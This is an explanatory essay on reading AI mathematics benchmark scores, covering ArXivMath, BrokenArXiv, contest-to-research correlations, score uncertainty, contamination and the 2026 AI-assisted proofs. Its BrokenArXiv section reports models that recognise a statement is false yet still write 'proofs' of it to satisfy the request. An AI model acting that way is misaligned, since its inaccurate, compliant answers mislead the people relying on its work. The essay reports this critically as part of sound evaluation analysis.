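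ArXivLean requires a formal proof in Lean of a result from a recent paper. One problem is to prove that there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 equal balls around a central ball in 12-dimensional space so that all of them touch it. A program then checks every step of the proof and confirms that the model has not altered the statement. The September edition has 53 problems.

| Model | ArXivMath (October) | BrokenArXiv (October) | ArXivLean (September) |
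|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% (1st) | 80.2% (1st) | 35.8% (3rd) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% (2nd) | 39.8% (3rd) | 39.6% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% (3rd) | 77.8% (2nd) | 47.2% (1st) |

These three models rank in exactly the opposite order on ArXivLean as on ArXivMath, and the correlation between their scores on the two benchmarks is −0.92. Adding Kimi K3.1 Pro, a weaker model that scored 45.7% and 17.0%, changes the correlation to 0.83. ArXivMath scores separate Kimi K3.1 Pro from the three leaders well, but they don't show which of the leaders is best at formal proof.

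The reversal may also be partly luck. The ArXivLean scores correspond to 19, 21 and 25 problems out of 53, and their 95% intervals overlap heavily (23% to 49% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 34% to 61% for Opus 5.5). If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would still appear about one time in five. The mix of subjects also differs. About half of the ArXivLean problems are in combinatorics, while geometry and topology form the largest group in ArXivMath. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may lead because it is good at coding.

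Luck can't explain how far Gemini 4 Argon trails Opus 5.5 on BrokenArXiv. The two models are too close to separate on ArXivMath, where Opus 5.5 was ahead in August. On BrokenArXiv, Gemini 4 Argon was at least 23 points behind in every edition from August to October, and 38 behind in October. Giving up on every problem would have earned it a much higher score. The choice of judge also made little difference. When three other models re-marked the September responses, Gemini 4 Argon's score rose by 1.3 to 2.3 points.

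BrokenArXiv scores depend on a model's habits as well as its mathematical skill. In an experiment on the March edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% when it was asked to prove the false statements. When it was asked instead to decide whether each statement was true or false, it classified 60.7% of the false ones correctly. So it could often recognise a false statement but tended to go along with the request for a proof. This habit matters to a mathematician who wants to rely on a model's proofs, but scores for final answers don't measure it.

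GPT-6.1 Sol's high score reflects correct verdicts as well as abstentions. On 53 false statements, with two attempts at each, it claimed a proof twice and rejected the statement 55 times. On the corresponding true statements, it claimed a proof 70 times and rejected the statement twice. All four mistakes were on the same question, where the model relied on a well-known "theorem" from 1996 that the new paper had refuted.

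### Olympiad scores and research careers

Among people, contest scores predict later research achievement. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000 by matching their names to databases of mathematics PhDs, publications and citations, and to lists of Fields Medallists and speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

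After controlling for contestants' country and year, each additional IMO point (out of 42) was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Ten additional points were therefore associated with a 10 percentage point higher chance of a PhD, a large difference given that only about 22% of the contestants earned one. Points on harder problems predicted later success better than points on easier ones.

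The gap was largest for the most exceptional achievements. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics programme. But only about nine contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal, so the multiple could easily have been quite different.

High scores might also help careers directly, by giving people confidence or getting them into better universities. To test this, Agarwal and Gaulé compared contestants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one. Their earlier draft, *Talent matters* (2018), attributes the correlation to underlying talent.

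IMO scores still left much unexplained. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a mathematics PhD than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, about the same difference as 16 IMO points made. They also produced 34% fewer publications. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that research includes forming concepts and hypotheses, that research problems may have no solution, and that some people become excellent mathematicians without doing well at olympiads.

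Very fast problem solvers can become ordinary researchers. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes a description of Cambridge undergraduates who solve in minutes problems that take their teachers hours, but who "are not always the most successful research mathematicians".

The contestants' scores also varied enough to tell them apart, with an average of 16 points out of 42 and a standard deviation of 11. Several AI systems now get all 42 points, so their IMO scores can't be used to compare them the way Agarwal and Gaule compared people.

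### From people to models

A child who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head will probably do well in mathematics lessons, because memory, concentration and an interest in numbers help with both. A pocket calculator does the same multiplication instantly without using any of these, so its correct answers are not evidence that it understands fractions.

Language models are far more general than calculators, but developers train them on enormous numbers of problems like those in the tests. A milder form of this problem may affect human contestants. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from poorer countries later produced less research, and suggest that one possible reason is that they trained harder for the IMO. If so, the same score would reflect more preparation and less underlying ability. A model can train on more contest problems than any person could attempt in a lifetime.

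The problems that are difficult for models also differ from those that are difficult for people. Math Kangaroo is a multiple-choice contest mainly for younger pupils, and its problems often rely on pictures. People find it much easier than the AIME, so a person with a nearly perfect AIME score could expect to do very well on it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3% on the 2025 problems. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models often made mistakes when they had to reason about the image itself instead of a description of it. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that other tests are also trivial for people and hard for models, and therefore replaces the single scale with four.

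Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie model scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, one that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and one that found a single general factor.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores behind Epoch's capabilities index. This method finds weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark, including a mock AIME and FrontierMath, a positive weight, so it looked like general ability.

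The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of working with software and negative weights to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on every task, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers work on many skills at once because customers want all of them. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world.

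If the link between competition scores and other mathematical skills is deep, a rise in scores would mean that modelling and conjecturing had probably improved too. If the link is contingent, those skills would improve only if developers had also trained for them, which is harder because nobody has an easy way to mark such work.

Claude's later record fits the contingent world a little better. A year after that analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest ArXivLean score and Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness of Anthropic's models in advanced mathematics did not last. But the weakness could also have disappeared because general ability rose.

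A small training experiment by the MathArena team gives similar evidence. The team applied its question-writing procedures to older papers to produce almost 6,000 questions, then trained a small model on a larger model's answers to them. The small model improved by 2.8 percentage points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. The same training can raise two mathematics scores by very different amounts, although one small model isn't enough to tell whether this is typical.

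### Contest scores and the research record of 2026

Contest scores approached their maximum between early 2025 and mid-2026, and major research results followed within months.

| Date | Contests | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o4-mini scores 91.7% on the AIME | |
| July 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI each score 35 out of 42 at the IMO | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the AIME and 98.2% on the USAMO | |
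| May 20, 2026 | | OpenAI's model solves the unit distance problem |
| July 2026 | Several companies report full marks at the IMO | |
| August 1, 2026 | | OpenAI releases ten results |
| September 8, 2026 | | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 6, 2026 | | OpenAI releases results on 372 problems |
| November 20, 2026 | | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

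In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly 1 apart among n points on a plane. A 10 × 10 grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, and a large square grid has almost 2n. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, so the advantage over a simple grid grows without limit as n increases.

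Mathematicians soon used the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that had followed from it by August, including one that disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The ten new results were on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade, in subjects from sphere packing to quantum complexity.

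These successes don't establish a success rate because, as Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. A system that solves ten problems out of 20 is much more reliable than one that solves ten out of 10,000, even if the ten proofs are the same.

The October release did include the total number of problems posed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The 722 papers cover 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

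A 6% success rate on open problems is remarkable because nobody had solved any of them before, though it would be terrible in a contest, where every problem has a known solution. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's subscription service for heavy users. By comparison, the Navier–Stokes project a month earlier had cost millions of dollars in computing.

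*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the next result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 17 million lines of Lean long, probably more than people had ever written in that language. A day later, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

People who took contest scores as a sign of coming research results were right. The unit distance result came only ten months after the two gold-medal scores. But this evidence has the same weakness as a correlation across models released years apart. Nearly every AI score rose between 2025 and 2026, so someone who had watched only coding benchmarks could have made the same prediction.

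The scores were much less useful for judging how fast research ability was improving. o4-mini scored 91.7% on the AIME in 2025, which left later models at most about 8 points to gain. On MathArena's current research benchmarks, o4-mini has an estimated score of 17.6%, while GPT-6.1 Sol has 80.6%. Contest results also didn't predict which companies' models would contribute to major proofs. Anthropic was not one of the two companies that scored 35 points in July 2025, but 16 months later its model helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

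Some people who dismissed the scores were talking about the models of the time, and the evidence supported them. In spring 2025, models with excellent AIME scores earned very few points on the USAMO. Others concluded that language models could only ever do contest tricks, or were bad at mathematics in general. When the ten results came out, Zvi Mowshowitz recalled in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people used to gloat about this. Those conclusions were wrong, and the argument for them was weak even before the results came out, because a test that doesn't measure research ability can't show that a model lacks it.

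Epoch AI called the unit distance result an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. The later results make that conclusion much stronger, but they all solve problems that people had already stated. OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 problems to work on.

The Riemann proof also involved human judgement about where to look. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier setting and steered the search towards another where combining two ideas might work. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

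## How to read a reported score

Most people see these results as a single figure in an announcement, such as "90% on AIME". Before relying on that figure, a reader can check four things:

1. How many problems the test had, which determines how far luck could have moved the score.
2. Whether the model could have trained on the problems.
3. How much effort the model could spend, which tools it had, and how the developer turned several attempts into one score.
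4. Whether the test covers the skill in the claim.

### Thirty problems

A score of 90% on the AIME's 30 problems means 27 correct answers. These problems are a small sample of all those the setters could have written. If a model would solve a share p of that larger pool, its score on n problems has a standard error, or typical error due to luck, of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.9 and n = 30, the standard error is 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, which is roughly 11 points either way, from 79% to 101%.

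The impossible upper limit shows that the formula works badly for high scores on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the formula on 80,000 simulated tests. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval as one alternative, which never goes above 100%. For 27 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 74% to 97%. Both methods treat the problems as a random sample, but AIME setters mix easy and hard ones, so the real uncertainty is probably a little smaller.

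Published results contain the same flaw. Dekoninck and colleagues report an interval of 91.7% to 101.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 96.5% on the August ArXivMath questions, although no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval is about 88% to 99%.

A perfect score is even more misleading, because the usual formula then gives an uncertainty of zero. A model that fails 10% of such problems still has a 4% chance of getting all 30 right (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score barely rules out a failure rate of 10%. After n correct answers and no mistakes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 problems, which is ten years of AIME papers.

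*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions. Suppose one model solves 27 of 30 problems and the other solves only 24 of those 27. They differ on three problems, and if the models were equally good, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, they would have to differ on six problems, all favouring the same model, which is a gap of 20 percentage points.

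Larger gaps between scores are easier to establish. On 143 contest problems in 2025, *MathArena* could separate most of its 15 current models, whose averages ranged from 51% to 88%, but could not establish which of the top three was best.

### More runs, same problems

Averaging several runs of a model reduces this uncertainty, but only up to a point. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

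(D + R/K)/n.

Here D measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, R measures the randomness of its answers to a single problem, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second term.

In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so D is 1/12 and R is 1/6. The table shows what this means for a short test.

| Problems | Runs of each | Answers | 95% uncertainty |
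|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | ±18 points |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | ±13 points |
| 30 | 32 | 960 | ±11 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | ±9 points |

Testing a model on 120 different problems gives a more precise estimate of its ability than collecting 960 answers to the same 30. With 30 problems, the uncertainty in this example stays at 10 points or more, however many times the model is run.

Reported AIME scores can have wide margins of uncertainty. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) collected 32 answers to each 2026 AIME problem, and one untrained base model scored 8.4%, plus or minus 8.1 points. Treating the model's 960 answers as independent would have given a margin of less than 2 points. *STEPS* (2026) reports a small model's score on the 2024 AIME as 77.1%, with an interval from 62.7% to 89.4%, and avoids drawing conclusions from score gaps on the AIME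 alone.

*MathArena* gives o3's average of 87.6% an uncertainty of 2.7 points, which is what 572 independent answers would produce. But o3 answered only 143 problems, four times each. The uncertainty is large enough for predicting o3's score on the same problems, but too small for predicting its score on new ones.

A model's score can depend a lot on which problems are chosen. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares several models on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025, and most of the models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams than on others. The 2025 problems were new, but those from 1994 had been public for decades.

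Scores from a single run are even less reliable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points. When the team retested several published improvements to one of these models, the gains were no bigger than the original model's variation between runs. The team recommends at least ten runs. Scores vary less for models that get nearly every problem right.

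Readers can sometimes tell from a score that it is an average of several runs. One run on 30 problems can give 90.0% or 93.3% but nothing in between, so a score of 91.7% must be an average.

### Problems the model had seen

Contamination nearly always raises a score, and repeating the test does not reveal it. *MathArena* looked for it in 2025 by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A higher score on the 2024 problems, which had been online for about a year, could be a sign of contamination, but it could also mean that the 2024 exam was easier. The team used human results to adjust for difficulty. If 60% on one exam beat the same share of contestants as 65% on the other, an uncontaminated model that scored 60% on the first should score about 65% on the second.

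Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 paper than this comparison predicted. An early version of Alibaba's QwQ scored nearly 60 points higher. The excess was much smaller on the HMMT, which is less well known and therefore probably less common in training data.

The simplest way to check whether a model could have trained on a contest's problems is to compare the contest date with the date the developer finished collecting training data. The 2026 AIME problems have been online since February 2026, so models released that autumn may have trained on them.

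Using a new contest doesn't fully prevent models from having seen similar problems, because setters sometimes reuse ideas without knowing it. *MathArena* reports that similar versions of eight of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME could be found online. Most of the eight were easy, so the effect on scores was small.

Developers can also inflate a score without training on the problems, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Suppose ten versions each have a 90% chance of solving any given AIME problem. The highest of their ten scores will average about 97%, although the version that got it is no better than the others.

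### Effort, tools and attempts

The same model can get very different scores depending on its reasoning effort setting. On the 2025 AIME, *MathArena* reports that o4-mini scored 61.7% at low effort, 84.2% at medium and 91.7% at high. An announcement that gives only the high-effort score is accurate, but customers who use the model at low effort will get much worse results.

The number of attempts can matter just as much, as it did with the Leipzig questions. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt and gets credit if any of four independent attempts is correct, its expected score is 94%. Taking the most common of several answers is fairer, since users can do the same without an answer key.

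These differences help explain why two organisations can report different scores for the same model. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% in its own test. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software or more computation, or tested on different problems.

Test settings can also make a model look worse than it is. Dekoninck and colleagues list cases from their own platform, most of which they caught before publication:

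- On Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, they let models run code up to 20 times per problem. Raising the limit to 200 doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%.
- Gemini 3 Flash failed some fairly easy problems because the words "think step by step" in the instructions made it stop reasoning too soon.
- The company hosting the GLM models cut off requests that seemed idle for several minutes, so the models often failed on hard problems that needed more time.
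- Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly perfectly on the 2026 AIME but poorly on a harder set, where it kept running out of space for its reasoning. The team fixed this with a setting that Anthropic's own software warned against using.

Every model had the same 20-step limit, so the comparison was fair in one sense. But it tested whether models could solve the puzzles within that limit, which few users would care about.

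Even hardware can affect a score. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same small models on five computer clusters, one model's score on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 8 points. Some other changes make little difference. Dekoninck and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash in three harnesses, and its ArXivMath scores were all between 40% and 43%. The safest comparisons come from a single evaluator who has tested all the models and looked into any suspiciously low scores.

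### What benchmark papers report

Readers often can't make these checks because the information is missing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The team used keywords, AI screening and human judgement to select them from 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. 29 experts then assessed how well each benchmark supported its authors' claims.

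Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. Most (78.2%) defined that ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least some answers were scored by exact match with a key, as on the AIME, in 81.3% of the benchmarks.

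These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests that companies published themselves. Still, neither limitation seems likely to have made a majority look like 16%.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

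1. Define the ability and state which parts of it the test leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, so that models don't lose marks for formatting, for example.
3. Choose questions that represent the full range of the task.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused questions.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
6. Report the number of questions and the uncertainty in the scores.
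7. Study the mistakes to see whether they come from a lack of the intended ability.
8. Explain why the score supports the claim.

AIME contestants can't use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, although a code interpreter would help with those.

Bean and colleagues also apply the list to GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to test such broader claims. Scores on different tests of one ability should agree with each other, and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. The benchmark correlations in the previous section fit this pattern only weakly.

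### Matching the claim to the evidence

People often mistake a high score for general ability. Suppose a hospital buys a model because it scored 90% on the AIME, then uses it to decide how many nurses to schedule on winter nights. The model may calculate correctly from last year's average without requesting data on flu season. The hospital could not have predicted this from the model's AIME score, because AIME problems supply every number a solver needs.

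A missing score doesn't show that a model lacks a skill. In MathArena's autumn 2026 results, DeepSeek V4.1 has a dash instead of a score for formal proofs. The dash means that the evaluation was missing or incomplete, not that the model scored 0%. Similarly, the lack of a good test for conjecturing is not evidence that models can't conjecture. Even a low score can mislead, as DeepSeek-V3.2's 25% on Project Euler did.

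The table below lists five claims that a developer might make, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | What 90% on the AIME contributes |
|---|---|---|
| It solves contest problems | Scores on several contests held after training, with the effort, tools and number of attempts stated | Direct evidence, with an uncertainty of about 11 points |
| It proves theorems | Complete proofs marked by experts who don't know which system wrote them, or formal proofs of statements that a person has checked | Weak evidence, because a correct answer can come with an invalid proof |
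| It is reliable when wrong | Tests with false statements and problems it can't solve, to see whether it admits failure, plus true statements to check that it doesn't simply refuse everything | None, because a confident wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero |
| It models real situations | Full reports on open-ended problems, with experts judging the assumptions and comparing the predictions with what happened | Evidence about the calculation step only |
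| It does independent research | New results on questions it chose itself, which mathematicians find worthwhile, with a record of human help and of failed attempts | Very little, because the setters chose the questions and knew the answers |
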